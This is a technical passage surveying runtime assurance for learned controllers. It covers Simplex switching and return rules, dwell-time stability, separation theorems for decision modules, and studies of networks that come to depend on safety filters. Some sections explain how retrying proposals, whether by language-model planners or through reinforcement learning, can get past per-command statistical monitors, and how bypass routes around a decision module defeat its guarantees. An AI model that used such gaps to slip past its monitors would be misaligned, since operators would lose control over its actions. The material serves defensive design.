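The backup β may continue only while checks find N true. The safety rule keeps the original rule's three premises, with the monitored backup in the third, and adds a fourth, ¬N ⊢ M. When a check finds N false and stops the backup, the system must therefore satisfy M, the condition for primary control. The conclusion is again that S is true at the end of every run.

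N sets only the latest point at which the backup must stop. The backup's loop may end after any repetition, and if M is true by then, the primary takes over even if N still holds. The proof therefore covers both early and late returns, so a designer can make the real module wait longer before returning control without having to prove safety again.

### Returning control of the braking car

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and brake at 5, and there is a check every tenth of a second. The backup takes over when the gap is just under 11.41 metres, which leaves 1.41 metres of spare distance beyond what the car needs to stop. If the return condition were the same as the switching condition, the primary would regain control at the next check, because the car would have slowed to 9.5 metres per second and would need only 1.34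 metres of spare distance.

A more cautious designer might require enough spare distance for two periods of full acceleration, which is 0.28*v* + 0.056 metres. The spare distance stays at 1.41 metres during full braking, so the car meets this condition once its speed falls to about 4.85 metres per second, after about 1.03 seconds. The module detects this at its next check, 1.1 seconds after the switch. This return condition fits NASA's safety rule if N means that the spare distance is too small for two periods.

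The primary now has at least two periods in control each time. If it always accelerates fully, the car moves as follows.

| Time | Event | Speed | Gap | Spare distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Backup takes over | 10 m/s | 11.41 m | 1.41 m |
| 1.1 s | Primary returns | 4.5 m/s | 3.44 m | 1.41 m |
| 1.3 s | Backup takes over | 4.9 m/s | 2.50 m | 0.10 m |
| 2.3 s | Primary returns | 0 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
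| 2.5 s | Backup takes over | 0.4 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.04 m |
| 2.6 s | Car is stationary | 0 m/s | 0.04 m | 0.04 m |

The car brakes three times in 2.6 seconds and, as in the earlier example, ends up stuck, this time 4 centimetres from the wall. A larger margin would space out the braking but could not prevent the car from getting stuck, because the primary uses up spare distance whenever it accelerates and braking never restores any. A backup that could reverse away from the wall would restore it, but then the same primary could drive the car forward and the backup could reverse it indefinitely.

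### Chattering at the boundary

*Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) examines a controller with a performance mode, which allows any command, and a safety mode, which takes over at the boundary of a precomputed region. Besides chattering, a continuous-time model can show Zeno behaviour, in which infinitely many switches occur in a finite time. Rounding errors can also push the state back and forth across the boundary, even when the exact equations produce no chattering.

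A common remedy is a dwell time, the minimum time a controller must stay in charge before the next switch. Kaynama and colleagues reject it because it would not preserve safety in their design. In the performance mode, for instance, a compulsory stay could leave a dangerous command in force after the plant has reached the boundary. In a Simplex system, the designer can safely impose a minimum stay on the backup, but not on the primary.

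Some designs blend the primary and backup commands before the plant's state reaches the boundary of its allowed region. A quantity φ measures how close the state is to that boundary, from 0 at the centre of the region to 1 at its edge. Below a chosen level α, the primary's command passes unchanged. Between α and 1, the backup's share rises linearly as (φ − α)/(1 − α). For example, with α at 0.5, the plant receives an equal mix of the two commands when φ = 0.75.

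This blend, unlike most, needs no new safety proof, because the existing proof allows any admissible command inside the region, and a mixture of two admissible commands is also admissible. The proof assumes that the controller can react the instant the plant reaches the boundary, so a version with periodic checks would need an extra margin. Kaynama and colleagues present the blend as a heuristic that reduces switching, and do not prove how often the modes will change.

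### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

A plant can go out of control through switching alone. As *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) points out, a switched system may be unstable even if every one of its subsystems is stable. A plant with two state variables, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two controllers is enough to show this. The controllers make the state follow *x*′ = *A*₁*x* and *x*′ = *A*₂*x*, where

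*A*₁ = [−1 10; −100 −1] and *A*₂ = [−1 100; −10 −1]

and the semicolon separates the rows of each matrix. Under either controller alone, the state spirals into the origin, circling it about five times a second. The spirals are stretched in different directions, *A*₁'s along the *x*₂ axis and *A*₂'s along the *x*₁ axis.

Suppose the module uses *A*₁ whenever *x*₁*x*₂ is negative and *A*₂ otherwise. The state moves clockwise, so each controller is active for exactly the quarter turn in which its spiral swings outwards. A quarter turn takes a twentieth of a second. In that time, stretching multiplies the distance from the origin by √10 and the inward spiral reduces it by only 5 per cent, so the distance roughly triples. Over a full turn, which takes a fifth of a second, it grows 82-fold.

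### How a dwell time restores stability

The proof that each controller is stable uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that is zero at the equilibrium, the state where the plant would come to rest, and positive everywhere else. If the function always decreases, the plant settles at the equilibrium. Suitable functions for the two controllers are

*V*₁ = 10*x*₁² + *x*₂² and *V*₂ = *x*₁² + 10*x*₂²

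Under *A*₁, the rate of change of *V*₁ is 20*x*₁(−*x*₁ + 10*x*₂) + 2*x*₂(−100*x*₁ − *x*₂). The *x*₁*x*₂ terms cancel, leaving −2*V*₁, so *V*₁ is multiplied by e^(−2*T*) over *T* seconds. The same calculation for *V*₂ under *A*₂ gives −2*V*₂.

At a switch, the analysis changes from one function to the other. Neither function is ever more than ten times the other, so the new value is at most ten times the old one. If each controller runs for at least *T* seconds before the next switch, the value changes by a factor of at most 10e^(−2*T*) from one switch to the next. This factor is less than 1 when *T* is greater than ln(10)/2, or about 1.15 seconds, so any longer dwell time guarantees that the plant settles, whatever the switching rule.

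The limit is almost exact for this plant. If the module switches every 23 quarter turns (1.14 seconds) and the state starts on the *x*₂ axis under *A*₂, the distance from the origin still grows by almost 1 per cent between switches.

*A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) credits Morse and Hespanha with the concepts of dwell time and average dwell time. An average dwell time of τ_a allows at most *N*₀ + *t*/τ_a switches in any interval of *t* seconds, where *N*₀ is a fixed allowance for bursts. In the example, the plant eventually settles if the average dwell time is above 1.15 seconds. But an allowance of four quick switches could let the state grow 82-fold first, so the plant could hit something before it settles.

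### Why the calculation fails for a black box

This derivation needs a Lyapunov function for each controller, the rate at which each function decreases, and a limit on the ratio between the functions. Engineers can obtain these for the backup, but for a black-box primary they have only a bound on its commands. The primary may not be stable. It may also drive the system toward a different equilibrium, but the dwell-time results described in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2024) require all the subsystems to have the same equilibrium.

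Existing theory covers switching between a stable controller and an unstable one. *Stability of Bimodal Planar Switched Linear Systems* (2021) limits the time spent in the unstable subsystem, called the flee time, and calculates how long the plant must then spend in the stable one to compensate. But the calculation uses the equations of both subsystems.

An engineer could rely only on a bound on how fast the primary can raise the backup's Lyapunov function. Suppose *A*₁ is the backup, with Lyapunov function *V*₁, and *A*₂ is the primary. At worst, *A*₂ raises *V*₁ by 311 times its value per second, while *A*₁ lowers it by only twice its value per second. Each millisecond of primary control would then require 156 milliseconds of backup control, so the primary would be in charge less than 1 per cent of the time. An engineer who knew both Lyapunov functions could let the primary control the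 system half the time.

Often no bound of this kind exists. For example, a robot may be exactly on its path, at the backup's equilibrium, when the primary steers it off. The backup's Lyapunov function then rises from zero, so no multiple of its value at the switch can bound it. As long as such a primary keeps regaining control, we can prove only that the robot stays within some distance of the path, not that it settles on it.

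### Waiting, or testing the state

Jäger and colleagues (2025) discuss average dwell time, but their module uses a fixed wait. It returns control to the primary once 12.45 seconds have passed and the primary's next command would leave the robot in the recoverable set. To get this figure, they simulated the backup from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. They then took the longest time the robot needed to settle near the path from any starting state in the region they use for switching.

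The wait makes it likely that the robot is close to its path when the primary takes over. It applies only to the backup and comes from tests of the backup alone, so it is not a dwell time in the sense of the stability theorem. The simulations also missed some of the worst cases. They had suggested a maximum deviation of 68 centimetres under the backup, but on a square track with sharp corners the robot strayed 94 centimetres with an undertrained primary, still inside the 1-metre limit.

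Waiting to return control also slows the robot. The backup drives at no more than 0.5 metres per second and covers about 6 metres before it can return control, while the straight sections of the square track are only 7.5 and 10 metres long. When switching between the backup and a fully trained primary, the robot averaged 0.49 metres per second on this track, the same as under the backup alone. The primary alone averaged 0.73 metres per second but broke the safety limit.

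In 2026, Jäger and colleagues replaced the wait with a test of the state. Control returns to the primary controller when *V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px* is at most α*c*, where *V* is the backup's Lyapunov function, *c* marks the edge of the ellipse in which they verified it, and α is a fraction that makes the test stricter. In their simulations with the model's own equations, the backup had control for 2.3 to 2.8 seconds on average, depending on the configuration, and never for more than 4.45 seconds. Part of the improvement comes from faster backups, which had target speeds of 1 or 1.5 metres per second.

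Jäger and colleagues justify dropping the wait by calling *V* a common Lyapunov function. *Stability of Reset and Impulsive Continuous-time Linear Switched Systems* (2023) states the theorem that a switched system is stable however it switches if all its subsystems share a Lyapunov function. But Jäger and colleagues verified *V* only for the backup controller.

In the two-variable plant, for example, suppose the backup *A*₁ returns control to *A*₂ at *x*₁ = 0, *x*₂ = 1, where *V*₁ is 1. *V*₁ then rises to 90 within a twentieth of a second, even though *A*₂ is stable on its own. No other function would work for both controllers, because a common Lyapunov function would rule out the switching pattern that makes this plant unstable.

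The ellipse test establishes that the primary starts from a state in which the backup works well. But an uncertified primary could repeatedly steer the robot from the ellipse to the edge of the recoverable set, with the backup bringing it back each time.

The gap between the ellipse and that edge probably does more to prevent chattering than the factor α. Jäger and colleagues tried α values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 in a more realistic simulator and found no systematic effect. They suggest that the gap alone may be enough, and leave the question to future work.

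### Proving that control comes back

Control can return only if the backup brings the plant to a state that meets the return condition and the module detects this. Desai and colleagues therefore require that, from every state in φ_safe, the plant eventually stays in φ_safer for at least one decision period. If the plant passed through φ_safer only between two checks, the module would not detect it. Their formula is stricter than their description. Read literally, it also covers every state on the way there, so the plant would have to be in φ_safer from the start.

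NASA's recovery rule makes a weaker claim:

¬M ⊢ ⟨((?M; m_M(α)) ∪ (?¬M; m_N(β)))*⟩M

Unlike square brackets, angle brackets mean only that at least one run ends with the property true. To apply the rule, the user proves that ¬N implies M and that, from any state where M is false, some run of the monitored backup reaches a state where M is true.

The strength of the recovery rule depends on what can vary between runs. If the backup follows one fixed trajectory from each state, the runs differ only in when they stop, so proving the rule shows that the plant reaches M at some moment. Suppose instead that a drone's backup flies it back to base at 10 metres per second and the model allows headwinds of up to 12 metres per second. The user can still prove the rule by choosing a run with no wind, even though the drone would never get back in a strong headwind.

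Slagel and colleagues apply the rule to the drone that moves sideways to avoid an oncoming aircraft. The primary may resume once the two have passed each other by more than the required separation *D*. To prove that this happens, they solve the equations of motion and choose a time when the aircraft are far enough apart. With the numbers used earlier, a drone that starts its manoeuvre 196 metres away meets the condition after 5.3 seconds if both aircraft fly at 20 metres per second. The proof requires a closing speed above zero, because two hovering aircraft would never pass each other. Slagel and colleagues expect a version of their logic that covers whole runs, not just end states, to allow a more robust recovery rule.

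A return can also take much longer than the model predicts. Jäger and colleagues certified states from which the modelled robot reaches the ellipse within 3.5 seconds. In one of their configurations, the physical robot averaged 12.7 seconds over four recoveries on the tightest circle. It stayed within its safety limit throughout, but control returned to the primary about as late as under the fixed rule of 2025.

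### Whether the mission can still be completed

Even if control always returns to it, the primary controller may repeat its mistakes unless someone retrains it. It may also issue safe commands that make the task impossible, and an ordinary switching condition does not detect these commands.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) adds a check for such commands. Its simulated car has to pass checkpoints and reach a goal without entering restricted areas or exceeding a fuel budget. Before the car carries out a command, a monitor predicts the car's position and progress several steps ahead. If the prediction includes an unsafe state or one from which the car could no longer complete the mission, a fallback controller takes over, keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

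Tests of the monitor inserted faults into the high-level commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or taking a route too long for the remaining budget. Over 108 runs, the car completed its mission 44 per cent of the time without any protection and 73 per cent with the new monitor. With a Simplex system that checked only driving safety, the success rate was also 44 per cent, and the system detected none of the mission faults. A monitor that checked the mission rules only for the current state detected 41 per cent of the faults but did not raise the success rate, often because it intervened too late.

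The success rate rose from 52 per cent when the monitor predicted one step ahead to 72 per cent when it predicted four, and barely changed with more steps. With four steps, the monitor rejected 8 per cent of acceptable commands in runs without faults. In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, with a pretrained neural network issuing the commands, the monitor raised the success rate from 28 to 75 per cent.

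These results come from simulation and are not a proof. The monitor predicts only one possible future for each command, and nobody has verified the fallback. In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback had taken over but could not save the mission, and in 24 the car also failed a driving-safety requirement. They conclude that the system needs better recovery and replanning more than better detection.

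A proof that the mission will succeed could use the same induction as a proof of safety, with progress and remaining fuel as part of the state, but the backup would have to be able to finish the mission by itself. Suppose a drone has ten minutes of charge, and its backup could reach the goal in six. The primary can waste up to four minutes, less an allowance for the decision period, before the backup has to take over. If the backup could only hover, the drone would use up its charge without getting any closer to the goal, so no switching or return condition could guarantee that it arrives.

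## Guarantees when the primary controller is learned

A learned primary controller that keeps making the same mistake needs retraining, which produces a different controller. The safety proof still holds if it doesn't rely on anything about the primary that retraining can change. For the braking car, the proof relies on the acceleration limit, the decision period and the rule that every command passes through the decision module, so it also applies to a new network if all three still hold.

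Retraining can break one of these assumptions even if the decision module is unchanged. Suppose the acceleration limit of 2 metres per second squared was based on how the old network behaved, not on what the engine can do, and the new network sometimes commands 3. At 10 metres per second, with a check every tenth of a second, the module still lets the primary keep control at a gap of 11.45 metres. If the new network then commands 3, the car needs 11.62 metres to stop and can hit the wall at 1.3 metres per second. Something outside the network, such as an engine limiter, therefore has to enforce the limit. A larger network might also use so much computing time that the decision module misses its deadline.

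### The separation theorem

In a September 2026 preprint, Wan and colleagues call this independence from the primary "separation" and state conditions for it. At each check, the decision module first computes a certified set of commands that it will accept. If the primary's proposed command is in the set, the plant executes it; otherwise, the backup takes over. The module makes a setwise error if the certified set contains any unrecoverable command, whether or not the primary proposes it.

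The first half of the theorem covers admission, or which proposals reach the plant. For any primary, the probability of executing an unrecoverable proposal is at most the probability of a setwise error, because only proposals in the certified set are executed. The two probabilities are equal for the worst primary, which observes the true state and the certified set and proposes an unrecoverable command whenever the set contains one. A low probability of setwise error is therefore necessary and sufficient to limit bad admissions for every primary.

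The second half concerns safety itself. Over *T* checks,

P(violation) ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η

where ᾱ_t limits the probability of a setwise error at check *t*, and η is the probability that the design-time proof of the backup and the plant fails to hold. The sum grows quickly. With ten checks a second and a one-in-a-million chance of error at each, the limit after an hour is 3.6 per cent plus η.

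This half is sufficient for safety but not necessary, because a plant can stay safe after a bad admission. Suppose the car's proof allows for a wet road, where braking may be as weak as 4 metres per second squared. The car then needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. The module wrongly admits a command that leaves the car at that speed 11 metres from the wall. If the road is dry, the backup still stops the car in 10 metres.

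### Why retrying defeats a test of single commands

Many decision modules test only the current command, using a learned score, random simulations or a statistical test. Wan and colleagues' counterexample shows that such a test can have a known error rate and still give no useful guarantee.

The test in the earlier example wrongly accepts 5 per cent of dangerous commands. If the primary controller submits one dangerous command after another until one passes, and the test's errors are independent, the probability that one passes within *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

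The risk added by retrying depends on how often the test's errors coincide. If the test makes the same error on every command, retrying adds no risk. The risk is highest when the errors never coincide, because their probabilities then add up.

| Dangerous proposals | Same error on all | Independent errors | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
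| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

Planners that use language models meet this problem in ordinary operation, because they propose another plan after a rejection or generate many plans and use one that passes. Wan and colleagues stress that the problem requires only variety and repeated attempts, not hostile intent. Zheng and colleagues want independent checks on the outputs of foundation models wherever engineers can formally specify what is correct. The retry example also shows that scoring each output is not an adequate check, even if the scores are well calibrated.

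Reinforcement learning can exploit the same weakness more slowly. A network that trains for millions of steps behind a statistical test has millions of chances to get a dangerous command past it. If such a command earns a high reward whenever it passes, training will make the network more likely to issue it.

A designer could limit the number of proposals per check and make the test stricter to compensate for multiple attempts. With at most ten proposals per check and an error rate of 0.5 per cent for each, the chance of at least one error per check is at most 5 per cent, whether or not the errors are independent. But the limit would not stop a primary controller with its own copy of the test from trying thousands of commands internally and submitting only one that passed.

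Calculating the whole set deterministically avoids the problem. At 10 metres per second and 11.2 metres from the wall, the car can accelerate at up to 0.97 metres per second squared until the next check and still stop in time. The module rejects every proposal above that limit, no matter how many came before it. If the sensor can only place the gap between 11.1 and 11.3 metres, the module uses 11.1 and lowers the limit to 0.49. If the true gap is outside that range, the error could still cause an accident, but the same error applies to every proposal at that check, so retrying does not increase the risk.

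A trained network that scores commands may be deterministic and still accept a few dangerous ones, which the primary may find through repeated attempts. The calculation must also guarantee that every command in the set is recoverable from every state the plant might be in. If it does, the admission terms in the formula are zero, and the remaining risk comes from the state estimate and the design-time proof. The preprint's second theorem gives a limit on what any decision module can achieve when its sensors cannot distinguish two states.

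The original Simplex designs did not face this problem because the primary submitted one command at a time and the switching test was deterministic. A safety filter based on barrier functions also avoids it if the filter has the exact state and a correct model, because its constraints define a set of permitted commands.

### Routes around the decision module

The theorem also assumes that the primary has no other path to the actuators. A maintenance connection between the planner's computer and the brakes would violate this assumption. If the primary can write to the actuators directly with probability *p*, the probability of an unrecoverable command is at least *p* times the rate at which the primary issues such commands, and nothing limits that rate.

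A bypass can also be a rule inside the module, such as one that skips the module's calculation when the primary reports high confidence. A primary that always reports full confidence would then control the plant unchecked. The module can safely take advice from the primary if the advice can only remove commands from the certified set. For example, a language-model planner might suggest a short list of manoeuvres, and the module could accept only those it has also certified.

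The theorem covers a single decision module on the path to the actuators. Wan and colleagues say the risk calculation would have to be redone for several modules on separate channels, as in Desai and colleagues' drone. The preprint contains proofs and small examples but no experiments.

### What a new primary can still spoil

The safety limit is the same however well the primary controller performs. The car's safety proof would still hold if a retrained network always commanded full acceleration, but the backup would keep taking over and the car would end up stuck near the wall, as in the earlier examples. Engineers still have to test every new version to see how often the backup intervenes, whether the task succeeds and how smoothly the machine moves.

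Smoothness suffers especially when a learned controller does not account for the module that corrects it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which such controllers kept attempting unsafe commands, and the repeated corrections made the plant oscillate.

In practice, a poor primary controller can also increase the danger, because an assumption might fail at each handover. In Desai and colleagues' simulated drone flights, every crash occurred after the system correctly decided to switch but the backup process ran too late. With the same timing fault, a new primary that caused twice as many handovers would probably lead to more crashes.

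### Retraining while the backup is in control

The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues was an early attempt to reduce interventions by retraining the primary controller during operation. While the backup controls the plant, the neural network continues to propose commands. A simulator predicts where each command would have taken the plant one step later, and the training program rewards or penalizes the network accordingly, so the network can learn from dangerous commands without executing them. The switching test checks each command when it is proposed, so changing the network does not affect the safety proof.

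For the simulated rover, an unrecoverable command carried a penalty of 20,000 points, and reaching the target earned 10,000. Every other step carried a small penalty that grew with the distance to the target. The backup was in control for 70,974 time steps over 10,000 journeys, and the network received one update in each of those steps. Phan and colleagues then tested successive versions of the network, without the backup, from the same 1,000 starting states. A run ended if the network issued an unrecoverable command.

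| Retraining updates | Unrecoverable command | Ran out of time | Reached target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Continuing the original training for another 3 million samples helped less than these 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues attribute the advantage of online retraining to its focus on states that the system visits. However, the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the table does not show how well the improvement carries over to a new obstacle layout.

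The artificial pancreas experiment started, by design, with a poorly trained network. The backup had to intervene in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When each network was tested without the backup from 1,000 starting states, the original reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did. The retrained network's average reward was 2.9 times the original's. The improvement was this large partly because the original network was poorly trained.

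Even after retraining, the rover's network issued an unrecoverable command in 8 of 1,000 runs, so it still needed the backup. Later research has mostly included the monitor in the original training, which raises the question of what a network learns when something else corrects its mistakes.

### Whether networks come to depend on the monitor

Phan and colleagues found severe dependence in networks trained to control an inverted pendulum. They trained networks with two learning algorithms for a million steps each. In one version, the backup replaced every unrecoverable command and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for its own command and the run ended safely. Tested alone, the networks that had learned from replacements issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. The penalised networks completed all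 1,000 runs of 500 steps. Networks trained with random recoverable replacements instead of the backup's commands also failed in every run. But each result came from a single training run, and reinforcement learning results can vary greatly between runs.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) made a much larger comparison in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 controllers in 88 configurations, with ten random seeds each, and tested every controller 100 times with the monitor on and 100 times with it off. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The next table gives success rates for one learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, and one kind of monitor, which simulates the backup controller before accepting a command.

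| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that learned controllers sometimes come to depend on the runtime assurance system's interventions, that the random seed partly determines which ones do, and that penalizing interventions makes this less likely. In two-dimensional docking, the penalty reduced dependence but did not eliminate it.

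The fall from 92 to 34 per cent probably overstates the harm the monitor did to learning. Controllers trained with neither a monitor nor a penalty docked by themselves in only 47 per cent of attempts, so part of the fall reflects the monitor's help to a mediocre controller during the test.

A learned controller can also succeed at its task while behaving dangerously. With another type of monitor, which uses a precomputed safe set, controllers trained without a penalty docked in 83 per cent of attempts once the monitor was off, but broke the speed limits in 155 of 230 time steps on average. Controllers trained with neither monitor nor penalty broke them in 132 of 261 steps. When training with the monitor included a penalty for interventions, the average fell to about one step per attempt. In this task, the penalty did more than the monitor to teach the controllers to behave safely. Across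 all the experiments, the most reliable method was to train without a monitor and penalise safety violations. This is possible only where violations during training do no damage.

### Why correction hides mistakes

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analyse a cause they call action aliasing. A safety filter turns many unsafe commands into the same safe one, so they all receive the same reward. At 11.2 metres from the wall, the car's filter would reduce commands of 1, 1.5 and 2 metres per second squared to 0.97. Training therefore does not favour the mildest of the three, and without the filter the car may accelerate at 2. Switching to a backup loses even more information, because every rejected command leads to the same full braking.

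A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, so that a command of 2 is penalized more than a command of 1. Markgraf and colleagues compare training that treats the filter as part of the environment with training that treats it as the last layer of the network. Aliasing is more harmful in the second approach because the learning signal disappears in the direction of the correction. With suitable penalties, though, this approach can match or outperform the first.

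*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) identifies a further cause. The filter keeps robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain almost none, and the network does not learn how to handle them without the filter. The paper's remedy, distillation, creates artificial near-collision states, computes the filter's action in each, and trains the network to copy those actions.

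Tests of the remedy used simulated robots that had to cross a space with obstacles. All the networks were trained with three robots and four obstacles. The table shows the share of 300 test episodes that had a collision after the filter was removed, first in the training setting and then with sixteen robots and two obstacles.

| Training method | 3 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, which rates the proposed commands | 98.3% | 100% |
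| Implicit Q-learning, which rates only the executed commands | 8.0% | 100% |
| Soft actor-critic with distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning with distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 2.0% |

Learning only from executed commands reduced collisions from 98.3 to 8 per cent here, but failed completely on Phan and colleagues' pendulum. On a single pendulum task, Hamilton and colleagues found that soft actor-critic learned well from corrected commands, while controllers trained by proximal policy optimisation lasted only 65 of 200 steps without the monitor. The effect therefore depends heavily on the learning algorithm.

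### Removing the filter or keeping it

Several groups train controllers with a filter so that they can later run without one. In *CBF-RL*, Ames and colleagues (2025) combine a filter during training with rewards for respecting its constraints, and report that a humanoid robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. When Gadipudi and colleagues, a rival group, adapted the method to their own task with three robots and four obstacles, 44 per cent of episodes ended in a collision. However, the method was designed for single robots, and with one robot the rate was at most 4 per cent.

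Gadipudi and colleagues also flew small quadrotors without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without any contact. They prove an upper bound on the probability of collision, but only for robots that can change velocity instantly, and only if the artificial training states cover the states the robots later encounter. For robots with inertia, like those in the table, they rely on tests. Even 300 episodes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 1 per cent, so such tests are far weaker evidence of safety than a proof about a decision module that stays in place.

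Oh and colleagues argue for keeping the filter. They prove that if a network performs almost optimally with a perfect filter, it will perform almost as well as the best possible safe controller when deployed with that filter. Depending on the filter is then harmless, because the filter is always there. In their simulations, training with the filter caused no safety violations, and the resulting networks performed as well as or better than networks trained without one.

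A perfect filter blocks a command only if the command would take the plant out of the viability kernel, the largest set of states from which some control law could keep it safe. Real filters rarely achieve this. A Simplex system with a strict return condition does not, because it blocks safe commands while it waits to return control to the primary controller. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a network through a learned filter, acknowledges that the equivalence is not a guarantee for its deployed controller.

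The network can still adapt to an imperfect filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and operation so that the network learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a network chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Removing the monitor and its penalty together shortened this wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds for a quadrotor. The quadrotor also strayed about three times as far from its target state by one measure. The experiment cannot separate the monitor's effect from the penalty's.

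A network that has adapted to one filter may perform badly behind another, so engineers who change the backup or the decision period may have to retrain the primary as well as prove safety again. The network's dependence on the filter also makes a failure of the decision module more dangerous. A missed check will probably cause no harm if the network rarely proposes unsafe commands, but it may cause an accident at once if the network relies on constant correction. Engineers can estimate this risk by running the primary in simulation with the decision module switched off.

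## Learned backups, learned certificates and uncertain state estimates

Engineers can replace a learned primary without a new safety proof because the proof doesn't rely on the primary. But designers also use neural networks in roles the proof depends on. A network may act as the backup, supply the certificate behind the switching condition, decide when to switch, or estimate the plant's state. An error in any of these roles can cause an accident directly, so the proof needs either a check on the network's output or a bound on its error.

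### Checking the backup's plan during operation

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, allow the backup to be an unverified neural network or optimisation program. Instead of proving in advance that the backup works, the decision module checks each of its plans before relying on it. Every decision period has five steps:

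1. The primary proposes one command.
2. The backup proposes a plan, which is a sequence of commands that begins with the primary's command.
3. The module predicts what the plan would do. It accepts the plan only if the plant would stay safe throughout, and would also stay safe if the last command then repeated forever.
4. An accepted plan replaces the stored one. After a rejection, the module keeps the plan it already has.
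5. The module sends the first command of the stored plan to the plant and deletes it, unless it is the only one left.

Suppose the braking car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 12 metres from the wall, with a check every tenth of a second. The primary proposes full acceleration at 2 metres per second squared, and the backup proposes full braking after that. The car would need 11.41 metres to stop, so the module accepts the plan and stores it. At the second check, the car is travelling at 10.2 metres per second with 10.99 metres left, and the primary proposes full acceleration again. Every plan that begins this way needs at least 11.85 metres, so the module rejects it. The module instead follows the rest of the stored plan, which is full braking, and the car stops 59 centimetres from the wall. The car would have stopped in the same place if the backup software had crashed or proposed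 a nonsensical plan at the second check.

The safety proof shows by induction that the stored plan is always safe from the plant's current state. The designer has to supply such a plan at the start. After the plant carries out the plan's first command, the rest of the plan is safe from the next state, and the module replaces a plan only with one it has checked. The proof holds whatever either controller outputs.

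*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) lists the design as safe only if the backup can recover the plant from every safe state. The theorem holds without that condition because, after a rejection, the module follows commands it has already checked, regardless of what the backup would do in the new state.

The proof needs an accurate model of the plant, a correct starting state for each prediction and a correct check. It also needs a justification that the plan ends in a situation that stays safe forever, such as a parked car or aircraft circling on paths that don't cross. The formal steps assume the calculation takes no time, so a real module has to start its prediction from the state the plant will be in when the new command takes effect. If the calculation runs late, the module abandons it and follows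 the stored plan.

A poor backup therefore reduces performance but not safety. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the primary keeps control throughout if its commands are always recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. Real backups and checks don't fully meet the last two conditions, so the module will sometimes override the primary even when its commands are recoverable.

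### Robots and aircraft with unverified backups

In one simulation, twelve robots started on a circle with a radius of 10 units and crossed to the opposite side. They had to stay at least 1.7 units apart. Both controllers solved an optimisation problem that did not guarantee collision avoidance. The module rejected ten plans, every robot reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

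However, the test for the end of each plan only requires that the robots' straight paths do not cross after the last command. Two robots driving towards each other along parallel lines half a unit apart would pass this test and then break the 1.7-unit limit. The module could instead calculate each pair's closest approach, which takes one short formula when both robots move at constant velocity.

The second case study used simulated F-16s that flew towards each other from the edge of a circle and had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The backup consisted of neural networks that compress the large lookup table of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers have analysed ACAS Xu mostly for two aircraft at a time, but Mehmood and colleagues adapted it to larger groups.

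| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on long detours. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft pass closer together and stay nearer to their intended routes.

Mehmood and colleagues say the aircraft provably avoid collisions, but the module checked each plan with an ordinary numerical simulation whose error nobody had bounded. With fifteen aircraft, the margin was only half a foot. The simulation may also be too slow. It ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so looking one minute ahead for fifteen aircraft would take 16 seconds on one processor, but the system chose new commands every two seconds. Simulating the aircraft in parallel could cut the 16 seconds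 to about one.

For plants with uncertainty, the module needs reachability analysis instead. For seven robots with a total of 28 state variables, a zonotope calculation took about 1.5 milliseconds with inexact sensors and 2 milliseconds with disturbances acting on the robots. The equations were linear, which makes the calculation much easier than in the aircraft problem.

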